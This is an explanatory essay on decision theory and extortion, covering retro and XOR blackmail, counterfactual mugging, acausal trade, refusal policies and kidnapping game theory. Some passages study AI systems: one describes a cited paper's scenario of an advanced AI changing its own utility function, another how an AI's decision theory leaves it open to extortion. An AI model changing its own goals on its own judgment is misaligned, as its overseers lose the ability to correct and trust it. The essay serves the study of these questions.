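*Retro blackmail* removes that causal route. The researcher already has a copy of the system's original source code. The system knows this and gets a chance to modify itself, for example by binding itself to refuse, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance too, and works out from the original code whether the system will take it. In effect, a copy of the system inside the researcher's reasoning faces the same choice. The system's losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

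| | Copy binds itself, so no virus | Copy does not, so virus released |
|---|---|---|
| System binds itself | 0 | 150 |
| System does not | 0 | 100 |

Under CDT, the system treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and compares its options within each column. Binding itself makes no difference in the first column and costs an extra $50 million in the second, so it declines. The copy declines too, and the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system certain that its copy would decline would pay $49 million to stop anyone else from binding it. A version of CDT that chooses policies does no better, because no policy the system adopts after it starts running can causally affect the older code.

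With a perfect predictor, the system and the copy must choose alike, so only the top left and bottom right cells are possible. A UDT or FDT system compares the losses in those cells, zero and $100 million respectively, and binds itself. (An FDT system would refuse to pay in any case.) With the same figures, an EDT system that had this chance would also bind itself, because doing so is evidence that the copy does. But if the virus reached it before it had bound itself, it would pay.

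Soares and Fallenstein use the case to argue that designers cannot rely on an advanced AI system to repair its own flawed decision theory. A system that started with CDT would adopt a new policy to protect itself against predictions that the policy could still causally affect, but it would remain open to extortion by anyone who had copied its code before the change.

The argument for binding oneself assumes that the system and its copy run the same algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether they do. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" there. He concludes that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets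 them, even when one is a simulation of the other.

MacAskill also points out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two, she can predict from nationality alone. FDT would then most naturally treat the match between prediction and choice as merely statistical, like the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case. By the same reasoning, an FDT target in mechanical blackmail would pay a threatener who chose her targets by nationality, because it would regard the letter as independent of its own decision procedure. Many methods lie between using nationality and running a full simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should flip at some point along that range.

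Yudkowsky and Soares say that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is how to work out what depends on a decision procedure. The problem matters least in retro blackmail, where the researcher has the system's actual code, and most where one person guesses what another will do. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related objection, that FDT agents imagine they can control abstract mathematics. They argue that a deterministic CDT agent compares several actions even though it can only take one, and that if this is legitimate, so is comparing several outputs of a function that can only have one.

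### XOR blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. In it, he asks for $1,000 and explains that he sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is. Soares and Fallenstein had introduced it as "evidential blackmail".

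| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, loses $0 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |

If the letter arrives, an agent following EDT reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, and that if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She pays, although paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, whereas in mechanical blackmail it stops a running program.

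Under CDT, she gives termites some probability that her choice cannot change, so paying just costs her another $1,000, and she refuses. FDT leads to the same choice for a different reason. If her procedure gave the output "pay", she would receive letters whenever the house was sound and pay each time, and she would have termites just as often. If *p* is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, the two policies are worth

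$$V(\text{pay}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,p - 1{,}000\,(1-p) \qquad V(\text{refuse}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

so paying is worse by $1,000 × (1 − *p*). In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the bad news is a company scandal with a probability of 0.4% that would cost an AI investor $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A policy of refusing then loses $0.6 million on average and a policy of paying loses $100.2 million.

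The defences of EDT used in the smoking case do not help here. In the "tickle defence", an agent's urge to smoke already tells it whether it probably has the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains that this fails when the link between the choice and the bad news is perfect, because even complete self-knowledge does not break it. Another defence is to choose only acts that one would still endorse after learning that one was going to perform them. But a homeowner who learns that she will pay still endorses paying, because it means that she has no termites. Choosing a policy before the letter comes does help. Even by EDT's own conditional probabilities, a policy of paying is then no evidence about termites, so the calculation favours refusing.

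XOR blackmail involves no threat, although Casper calls it a type of extortion. The predictor did not bring the termites and does not plan to harm anyone who refuses. A homeowner who refuses is exactly as well off as if he had never taken an interest in her house, and no other plausible baseline makes refusing worse for her. The letter still counts as extortion under the incentive test, because being expected to pay leaves her worse off. The test is too broad to use alone, since it would also count a swindler who sells worthless tickets to gullible people. XOR blackmail is closer to a swindle, in which the predictor arranges for good news to arrive only when the homeowner will pay for it. An agent's refusal here is therefore poor evidence that it would resist real threats. A follower of CDT, for example, refuses to pay in response to this letter but pays in mechanical blackmail.

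## How acausal extortion differs from acausal trade and counterfactual mugging

An agent that follows UDT refuses a predictor's threat because of what the predictor would do if it expected payment. The same reasoning leads the agent to pay $100 in counterfactual mugging and, in acausal trade, to do favours for agents it will never meet. In all three cases, the agent accepts a loss in its own situation because of what a predictor does elsewhere. This raises the question of whether one decision procedure can refuse the extortion and still accept the other two.

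### Paying after the coin has landed

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails. Paying now brings the agent nothing, and the two will never meet again. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays was worth

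$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950$$

and being someone who refuses was worth nothing.

Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they kept the $100. Nesov's agent has no such chance. In that position, a CDT or EDT agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses, while a UDT agent pays. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out more generally that an agent with no chance to bind itself gets the same results by acting as it would ideally have bound itself to act. The paper treats this as one of two ingredients of FDT, along with a different notion of causality, so an FDT agent also pays.

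The name "mugging" is misleading. In Casper's version, Omega asks for the money but does not extort it. An agent that refuses to pay after the coin lands tails is exactly as well off as if Omega had never appeared.

A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, and a man buys one for $100 on behalf of a friend who is out. The ticket loses, and he asks the friend to repay the $100. Some readers thought the friend owed him the money, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that the friend has a relationship to protect, which nobody has with Omega.

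*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging but no generous stranger. A player draws a high or low card and may show it to an opponent who reasons well about her. She loses nothing if he is sure the card is low, $1 if he is sure it is high, and 25 cents if he can't tell. Showing a low card therefore saves her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses only 25 cents. The better policy is to accept the 25-cent loss when her card is low so that she loses less when it is high. *Embedded Agency* adds that this way of choosing only makes sense if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation it might face.

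Paying Omega is harder to defend than refusing a threat in one respect. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that refuses threats never receives one, so it loses nothing by refusing. An agent that pays Omega loses $100 whenever the coin lands tails. Someone could therefore refuse threats because refusers don't get them, and still keep the $100 because no policy would have made the coin land heads. UDT doesn't permit this combination because it averages over both results of the toss even after the agent has seen one.

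The value of paying also depends on what else the agent might meet. Another commenter invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Before the agent opens it, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Nesov replied to a similar worry that the agent commits itself to paying only in exactly the situation he described, not to paying anyone who asks.

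### A favour for an agent that may not exist

Two agents that trade acausally each work out what the other would like and provide it, without any contact. LessWrong's reference page *acausal trade* gives a minimal example with one agent that values time and another that values space. Suppose the first is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, and the second is in one with plenty of time and little space. Each can turn its surroundings into 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what the other wants. If they work for each other, each gets 10 units, which is 9 more than if they work for themselves.

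According to LessWrong, neither agent could cheat by keeping its 1 unit once the other had committed itself, because a partner good enough at prediction to trade would foresee this and do no favour in return. The agents don't have to be alike, or even know that the other exists. If the first agent thinks there is a probability *q* that a partner exists and will reciprocate, giving up 1 unit brings it 10*q* units on average, so it should do the favour if *q* is above 10%. The weaker agent must also be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger one.

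The prisoner's dilemma between identical agents is similar to this trade but simpler. The agents defect under CDT and cooperate under FDT. In the version Soares and Fallenstein use, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. They think cooperation is still prudent if the other agent is only 90% likely to make the same choice. The expected payoff is then 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, and the two payoffs are equal when that likelihood is 75%.

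*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that agents who are merely similar should do what CDT recommends. In its version of the dilemma, Alice and Sue each know little about how the other makes decisions, and both are certain that they will never face the situation again. If the paper is right, similarity alone does not give strangers a reason to trade. They would also need detailed knowledge of each other, of the kind that a silent threat requires.

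In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong separates two situations that the term "acausal trade" can cover. He reserves "fully" for agents that will not interact even after they choose, such as copies in different universes. In the other situation, copies in adjoining rooms can meet after choosing, and a commenter argued that the prospect of meeting would dominate their decision.

*Acausal trade* models agents in separate rooms who are unsure whether the other rooms are occupied. It sets a further limit by excluding deals made "before existence", so an agent that might have had a different goal has no obligation to promote that goal. The paper warns that without this restriction, acausal trade might reduce to every agent maximising one utility function based on the prior.

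Counterfactual mugging resembles the deals that Armstrong leaves out, because the $10,000 would have gone to an agent in a world that never came about. An agent that trades only for benefits that may really exist somewhere can consistently refuse to pay Omega. An agent that pays needs some other reason to reject deals made before existence. One reason could be that the winner of the $10,000 would have shared its goals, whereas the beneficiary of such a deal might not.

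### The three cases compared

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of extortion in which a threatener can destroy the target's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to do so. To make the threat silent, suppose that the two are programs that run at different times and can predict each other. The later program can adopt a plan to destroy something worth $10,000 to the earlier one unless the earlier one has left it $1,000. It adopts this plan only if it predicts that the earlier program will pay. Judged in advance, a policy of paying is therefore worth −$1,000 to the earlier program, and a policy of refusing is worth $0.

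In the table, responding means paying Omega, doing the favour or giving in to the threat. The first four rows assume perfect prediction.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Acausal trade | Acausal extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being disposed to respond, before any observation | +$4,950 | +9 units | −$1,000 |
| Other party's average gain if the agent responds | −$4,950 | +9 units | +$1,000 |
| What happens if nobody responds | No money changes hands | Each agent gets 1 unit | No threats and no payments |
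| Would the other party act the same way if the agent did not exist? | No, it would have nobody to ask or pay | No, unless it wrongly believed that the agent existed | No, it would have nobody to threaten |
| What UDT recommends, and the accuracy it requires | Pay, above 50.5% | Trade, above 55% | Refuse, above 91% |

The same rule gives all three recommendations. An agent should respond if being disposed to respond is worth more, judged before any observation, than being disposed not to. It doesn't need to classify the proposal as a threat or an offer first. A CDT agent does the opposite in each case. It keeps the $100, keeps its 1 unit, and pays the later program once it has read the plan in that program's code. An EDT agent would also pay after reading the code. Before reading it, the agent would refuse, because refusing would be good evidence that the code contained no such plan.

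In acausal trade, acausal extortion and counterfactual mugging, the other party's behaviour depends on the agent. We therefore cannot distinguish trade from extortion by asking what the other party would do if the agent did not exist, although this question does distinguish both from natural hazards. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor, Omega, loses on average exactly what the agent gains, so nobody would run its game for profit. An agent has more reason to expect traders and extorters, because both have something to gain.

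The last row drops the assumption that the predictor never makes mistakes. Suppose it is right with probability *a*, whether or not the agent would respond, and the later program always destroys its target's property if it isn't paid. On average, an agent disposed to pay loses $1,000 × *a* and an agent disposed to refuse loses $10,000 × (1 − *a*). Refusing is better only if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Paying Omega and trading are worthwhile at much lower accuracy, because a mistake in those cases only means missing a benefit or receiving one undeservedly. If every predictor were right 80% of the time, an agent following the rule would pay Omega, trade and give in to the extortion.

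### Trades with a threat inside them, and a mugger who never pays

Two people can face a terrible outcome without a deal even when neither is extorting the other. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong imagines two people who will both die unless they trade water and food. He asks whether their deaths can count as the default when neither would ever want that outcome. Whatever the answer, neither person created the shortage to get better terms.

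Suppose instead that the agent that values space also plans to destroy 5 units of what its partner wants if it gets no favour. Without a deal, the partner now ends up with −4 units instead of 1. If the space-valuer still offers 10 units in return, the plan makes no difference, because the partner would have accepted anyway. But if it offers only half a unit, the partner gets more than −4 but less than the 1 unit it could have produced alone.

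If a partner is known to accept half a unit, the space-valuer has a reason to make such plans. The partner does better to use Zimmerman's baseline, which leaves out the other side's interference. It then accepts 10 units and refuses half a unit, so a space-valuer that predicts this gains nothing by adding the threat. As with the noisy neighbour, the partner must know how much of the bad outcome is deliberate, and it may be unable to find this out when it can only model the other agent.

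The other mixed case is a mugger who takes $100 on tails but pays nothing on heads. Being disposed to pay him is worth −$50 before the toss, so UDT recommends refusing. He makes no threat, since a refuser loses nothing, and his scheme is closer to the swindle in XOR blackmail. But after the coin has landed tails, his request sounds exactly like Omega's. If *h* is the probability that he would have paid on heads, being disposed to pay is worth

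$$-\$50 + \$5{,}000\,h$$

which is positive whenever *h* is above 1%. An agent that stopped there would pay on very weak evidence of honesty.

A commenter on Nesov's post posed as Omega, announced that the coin had come up tails and asked every reader for $100. Another replied that the message gave no sufficient reason to believe it. An impostor like this can claim tails every time. Each impostor costs a payer $100 and each genuine game is worth $4,950 on average, so paying everyone who asks loses money once there are 50 impostors for every genuine Omega. People known to pay without good evidence will face a higher ratio because impostors will seek them out. An agent that pays only when it has strong evidence that the offer is genuine gives impostors little reason to approach it.

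## Refusing every threat as a policy

An agent that pays everyone who claims to be Omega attracts impostors, and a target that pays threateners attracts more threats. A common response is to refuse every threat, however much a particular refusal costs. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Threateners make threats in order to gain something.
- They can tell, at least roughly, which targets will refuse.
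- They threaten those targets less often.
- The few threats that still reach a refuser cost it less than it would have lost by paying all the threats that its policy prevents.

Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, distinguishes deterring an adversary by threatening punishment from deterring it by denying the benefit it hopes for. Refusal deters by denial, because the threatener gets nothing. Whether denial is worthwhile depends on the fourth premise, which is a matter of arithmetic.

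### When refusing costs less than paying

Suppose a target that pays receives *p* threats a year and loses *d* each time, while a target that refuses receives *r* threats a year and loses *h* each time. The payer loses *pd* a year and the refuser loses *rh*, so refusing is better only if

$$rh < pd, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{r}{p} < \frac{d}{h}$$

If threateners sometimes back down, *h* is the threatened damage multiplied by the chance that they carry out the threat. If paying once leads to further demands, *p* includes those too.

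In mechanical blackmail, *d* is $1,000 and *h* is $1,000,000. Refusing is better only if a refuser receives fewer than one letter for every thousand that a payer receives. A perfect predictor never writes to refusers, so the condition holds. Suppose instead that she mistakes payers for refusers, and refusers for payers, with the same probability *ε*. A payer then gets a letter with probability 1 − *ε* and a refuser gets one with probability *ε*, so refusing is better only if

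$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < \frac{1}{1000}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.1\%$$

If the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail were 99% accurate, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a policy of refusing would lose $10,000 on average and a policy of paying would lose $990, so UDT and FDT would recommend paying. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to swap in a fallible predictor, but they are discussing XOR blackmail, where refusing never causes any harm and the predictor's errors don't change the recommendation to refuse.

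Errors hurt the threatener too, because publication also costs her $1,000,000. If half of her potential targets would pay and her error rate is 1%, then out of every 100 people she writes to, 99 send her $1,000 and one costs her $1,000,000. She profits only if her error rate is below 0.1%, which is also when her targets are better off refusing. So if she knows how accurate she is, she will find it worth sending only letters that a target should have a policy of refusing.

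This match disappears when carrying out the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. The earlier threatener's button destroys $10,000 of the target's money and costs her $500 to use. Refusing her demand for $1,000 is better only if her error rate is below about 9%. But if half of her potential targets would pay, she makes an average profit of $250 per threat even when she picks targets at random, which is a 50% error rate. At error rates between about 9% and 50%, her threats are therefore profitable and each target does better to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists this imbalance in harm as one of the conditions for extortion to work well.

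### Getting others to believe in a refusal

The second premise requires threateners to know who will refuse. They face a similar problem, since they must convince targets that they would carry out a threat even when they would lose by it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts this or punishes. Ellsberg lists four ways to make the punishment credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear to be irrational. Actually being irrational also works, and Ellsberg gives Hitler as an example.

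Targets can use some of the same methods. Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller knows about the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Similarly, someone who expects mechanical blackmail could bet $1,000,000 that they will never pay. Paying a $1,000 demand would then cost them $1,001,000, which is more than the scandal would. However, a threatener could persuade the other party to cancel the bet.

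A target can also make itself unable to comply. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock. As a "perhaps impractical suggestion", he adds that a law confining the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped would leave the kidnapper with nobody to ask for a ransom. These measures have to be in place and visible before the threatener commits himself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good, he writes, if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat.

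*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models two ways for a defender to show that it will fight. It can "burn money", accepting a loss at the outset, or it can take a step that will hurt it only if someone attacks and the defender backs down. A government that publicly vows never to pay terrorists is doing the second, because it would lose credibility by paying.

A target that expects many threateners can refuse the first few to build a reputation. Economists study this in the chain-store game, where a monopolist meets one new competitor after another and either fights each at a loss or gives way. The monopolist corresponds to the target, and fighting corresponds to refusing. According to *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026), Selten showed in 1978 that deterrence fails completely if the number of competitors is finite and everyone is known to be rational, though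 he found this result implausible. The monopolist gives way to the last competitor because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last competitor cannot change that, so the monopolist gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, allowed for a small chance that the monopolist is a "tough" type that always fights. If the series is long enough, an ordinary monopolist would then fight early competitors so that later ones would think it was the tough type. The early competitors expect this and stay out. Dilmé and Kolb add news about the monopolist's real type, which arrives after every round and gradually weakens a false reputation for toughness. They find that if fighting costs more than a certain amount, a longer series does not bring full deterrence, even when the monopolist is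 extremely patient.

An agent with a fixed policy of refusing threats corresponds to the tough type, and it benefits when outsiders learn its policy. A target that refuses only for its reputation may be unable to keep refusing if doing so causes it serious harm and threateners can learn its type in other ways.

### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

Some threateners would enjoy doing the harm. Armstrong's conditions for extortion exclude anyone who prefers carrying out the threat to the default, but a target may still have to deal with such a person. He finds the threat worthwhile even without the money, so he may threaten refusers as often as payers. If so, *r* equals *p*, and refusing is better only if *h* is less than *d*.

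Paying such a person may achieve little, because he might take the money and do the harm anyway. Schelling shows that some bargains need a promise as well as a threat, and that promises can be as hard to make credible as threats. Even so, suppose he demands $1,000, the harm would cost $1,000,000, and refusal deters nobody. Paying is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of harm by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

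If a target refuses every threat except those from spiteful threateners, other threateners have a reason to pretend to be spiteful. Schelling notes that a threatener may pretend to want revenge so badly that he would ignore the harm to himself, although this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. The exception is safe only if the target has evidence of spite that an ordinary threatener could not fake.

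Some threateners act for reasons unrelated to the target's answer. Schaub describes a model of states and armed groups in which leaders act mainly to strengthen support among their own followers, and the effect on outsiders is secondary. A group that impresses its members by making threats gains something even if nobody pays. A threatener that commits to a threat before considering how the target will respond is just as hard to deter. When *d*/*h* is 1/1,000, refusing every threat is worse than paying every threat if refusers would still receive even two in every thousand of the threats that payers receive.

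Threateners also make mistakes. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The target protects himself by becoming a person who ignores threats, and the threatener can see that he has. But then the threatener forgets this for a moment and makes the usual threat to get a coconut. If the target acts as he has trained himself to, both die. Parfit thinks the disposition was worth acquiring but denies that this makes it rational to act on it, much as Schwarz does. The example also shows that when the harm is death, such lapses must be very rare for refusal to be the better policy.

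A threatener who cannot read a target's policy approaches payers and refusers alike. One target's decision then doesn't change how many threats it receives, but the decisions of the whole population do. The threatener with the $500 button makes money from random threats only if more than a third of her targets pay. If nine out of ten refused, she would lose an average of $350 per threat and have a reason to stop. Each refuser bears all the harm from its own refusal while everyone shares the benefit, so *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats measures against extortion as a public good that people are tempted to let others provide. Agents that follow FDT have less of this problem if they know that many other targets use the same procedure, because each then decides as if it were choosing for all of them.

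A target can supplement refusal with punishment. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the target has its own button, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's. If the target is certain to press it after the threatener executes her threat, executing costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She then needs more than 71% of her targets to pay, up from a third. But the target loses $11,000 instead of $10,000 whenever she executes anyway. Others may also mistake preparations to retaliate for preparations to attack. Schaub regards Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba as a damaging error of judgement of this kind, since Khrushchev meant to deter an American attempt at regime change that he wrongly believed was coming.

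### Offers that look like threats

A policy of refusal also costs something when the agent turns down good offers by mistake. If it rejects *m* offers a year that would each have been worth *g*, refusing is better only if

$$rh + mg < pd$$

Suppose a payer receives one threat a year and loses $1,000, while a refuser receives none. If the refuser mistakenly turns down two offers a year worth $600 each, it ends up $200 a year worse off than the payer.

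*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an advanced AI system that changes its goals to protect itself, so that it would hate giving in to blackmail. The system would first have to distinguish blackmail from ordinary prices and from hard bargaining, such as insisting on $80 of a $100 sum. It might also want to bribe some of its enemies to join its side, which a crude aversion to giving in would prevent.

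Some protections don't require a definition of a threat because they limit what the agent can negotiate about. Schelling describes negotiators discussing tariffs on cheese and cars. If they have no authority to consider other goods, the other side gains nothing by threatening to raise a third tariff, but the two sides can still trade concessions on cheese and cars. Such limits can also rule out deals the agent would have liked. For example, secret voting makes voters hard to coerce but also prevents them from selling their votes.

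### Other targets and other threateners

Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, argues that a threatener may want to threaten even a known refuser in order to frighten others. He imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists and the extorter carries out the threat, the other nineteen learn that he is serious, so he might even hope that somebody refuses. With the $500 button and a demand of $1,000, punishing one refuser and collecting from the other nineteen would net him $18,500.

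The incentives depend on the number of parties on each side:

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | Neither has anyone else to impress, as with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War | Executing a threat frightens the other targets, so a lone refuser may suffer for their instruction |
| Many threateners | Refusing discourages the other threateners, and executing a threat impresses no other target | Both sides have reputations to protect, and several stable patterns are possible |

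A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is a single target facing many potential threateners, so refusing makes sense for it even when this leads to great harm. Several threateners might also compete by making larger and larger threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively doubts that this would work well for them, because a target that cannot satisfy everyone has more reason to refuse them all.

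Armstrong contrasts extortion with what he calls brinkmanship, where a party threatens to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless it gets better terms. Other partners will avoid someone known for carrying out such threats, so a target can insist on fair terms at less risk. The contrast depends on partners being able to go elsewhere. When a commenter raised the example of a dominant buyer such as Walmart, the reply was that small suppliers who cannot survive without its business have to deal with it, so its hard bargaining works more like extortion.

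When a threat is made without contact, no other target sees it carried out, but other targets may model the same threatener. If most of them would give in, a policy of punishing every refuser could benefit the threatener overall, even though each punishment leaves it worse off. A lone refuser is then in much the same position as one of the extorter's twenty targets. If all the targets would refuse, the policy gains the threatener nothing.

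### Refusing some threats and paying others

The condition *r*/*p* < *d*/*h* favours refusing when the demand is large and the harm is small. But a target that pays small demands and refuses large ones can still lose a large sum, because a threatener can demand $100 ten times from a target that pays anything up to $100. Schelling points out that breaking a threat into a series of small ones also makes it more credible, because the threatener can show he is serious on the first few without losing much. Paying small demands is safe only if making a threat costs more than the demand would bring in. For a silent threat, which may consist only of adopting a plan, that cost could be close to zero.

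A target could instead refuse unless the harm is very large. Suppose eleven potential threateners each want $1,000 and misread the target 1% of the time. Ten of them could do $50,000 of damage and one could do $1,000,000. At this error rate, refusing is better when the harm is below $99,000. The target's average losses are:

| Policy | To the ten | To the one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | $9,900 | $990 | $10,890 |
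| Refuse everyone | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Refuse only if the harm is below $99,000 | $5,000 | $990 | $5,990 |

The partial policy is the best of the three as long as the threateners' abilities are fixed. But it gives the ten a reason to find a way to do $100,000 of damage. If they can do so cheaply, the target pays all eleven and loses $10,890, the same as if it always paid. Schelling notes that a threat is never too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe, since a successful threat is never carried out.

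The target can then raise its limit to $200,000. If the ten can reach only $100,000, they gain nothing by trying, and the expected loss returns to $5,990. But the target will now also refuse someone who can do $150,000 of damage, losing $1,500 on average when paying would have cost $990. So a good limit is above what most threateners could reach with some effort, even though this means refusing some threats that would be cheaper to pay if nobody reacted to the limit.

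Others also have to believe in the limit. Schelling thought that commitments usually have to rest on a principle to be convincing. If a union says it will accept no less than $2.07½ an hour, people will ask why it would not take $2.02¼. "We never pay" is easier to believe than "we never pay to prevent less than $200,000 of damage", and a target that has made one exception will find it harder to persuade people that it won't make another. This matters less if threateners can read the target's code or predict it directly. Against such threateners, a partial policy can do better than refusing everything, if they cannot easily become the kind of threatener the target pays.

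## What kidnapping and hostage-taking show about refusing to pay

Kidnappers cannot inspect a government's decision procedure, so they have to judge from what it has said and done whether it will pay, and they may misjudge it or not care. Governments have responded to kidnappers' demands in different ways for decades, so their record can be used to check whether refusal deters threats. Two models from game theory describe when it should.

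### Selten's kidnapping game

Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, introduced a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family, which Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate and extend in *Kidnapping model*. The kidnapper first decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom *D*, and the family offers an amount *C* no larger than *D*. He then releases or kills the hostage, and the police catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

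Killing the hostage never benefits the kidnapper, because he forfeits the ransom and risks a punishment at least as severe. Selten keeps the threat credible by supposing that a low offer may provoke him to kill anyway, with probability

$$\alpha = a\left(1 - \frac{C}{D}\right)$$

where *a* is between 0 and 1. An offer of nothing gets the hostage killed with probability *a*, and an offer of the full ransom removes the danger. If the family values the hostage's life at *W*, it does best to pay in full any demand up to

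$$D^* = \frac{a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{W}{1-q}$$

If the kidnapper demands more than *D*\*, the family offers less as the demand rises, and eventually nothing. The kidnapper therefore demands exactly *D*\*, the family pays, and the hostage goes free.

Suppose *a* is 25%, *q* is 20% and *W* is $1,000,000. The kidnapper demands $250,000, which is worth $200,000 to him after allowing for the chance of capture. Kidnapping is profitable unless being caught would cost him more than $1,000,000.

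A kidnapper who knew that the family would offer nothing would not take a hostage, since he could only lose. But the family makes its offer after he has taken the hostage. At that point, paying costs the family $200,000 on average and offering nothing costs it $250,000, so it pays, as a CDT target does after receiving the letter.

With these numbers, a policy of refusal is better if refusing families suffer fewer than 80% as many kidnappings as paying ones. The general threshold is 1/(1 + *a*), which is always above one half, so in Selten's game refusal is worthwhile whenever it prevents at least half of all kidnappings. The threshold is this high because the kidnapper sets the ransom as high as the family will accept, so paying leaves the family nearly as badly off as refusing.

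In this model, better policing leads the kidnapper to demand more, because a family that is more likely to recover its money will pay more. His expected profit still falls. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether he kills or releases the hostage. If the police are more likely to catch a kidnapper who releases his hostage than one who kills, killing may become his better choice.

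### Why a vow of refusal may fail

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself in advance not to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, summarise the model. The government first chooses how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain by it. Let *s* be their chance of seizing hostages and *p* the chance that the government then gives in. They attack if

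$$s\,[\,p\,m + (1-p)\,n\,] > (1-s)\,c$$

where *m* is what they gain from concessions, *n* what they gain from holding hostages without winning any, and *c* what a failed attempt costs them.

If everyone believes the government's vow, *p* is zero. The terrorists still attack if *sn* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*, which can happen when hostages bring them publicity. A fanatical group that welcomes martyrdom may count even a failed attempt as a gain.

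Bringing *p* down to zero is also hard. A government makes its vow without knowing who will be captured, and if the hostages are valuable enough, it may find that holding out is worse than giving in. Sandler and Arce mention the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren that terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. Terrorists who expect such exceptions have a reason to look for valuable hostages.

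Lapan and Sandler show that whether a no-negotiation policy works depends on a credible vow, complete information, terrorists who gain only from concessions, and enough security to stop them from seizing hostages. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice. They think only something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty would stop a government from going back on its word. An agent that really followed UDT would not need the penalty, but it would have to decide in advance whether its policy covered the most valuable hostages.

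### Does refusal reduce the number of people taken?

The American policy dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian.

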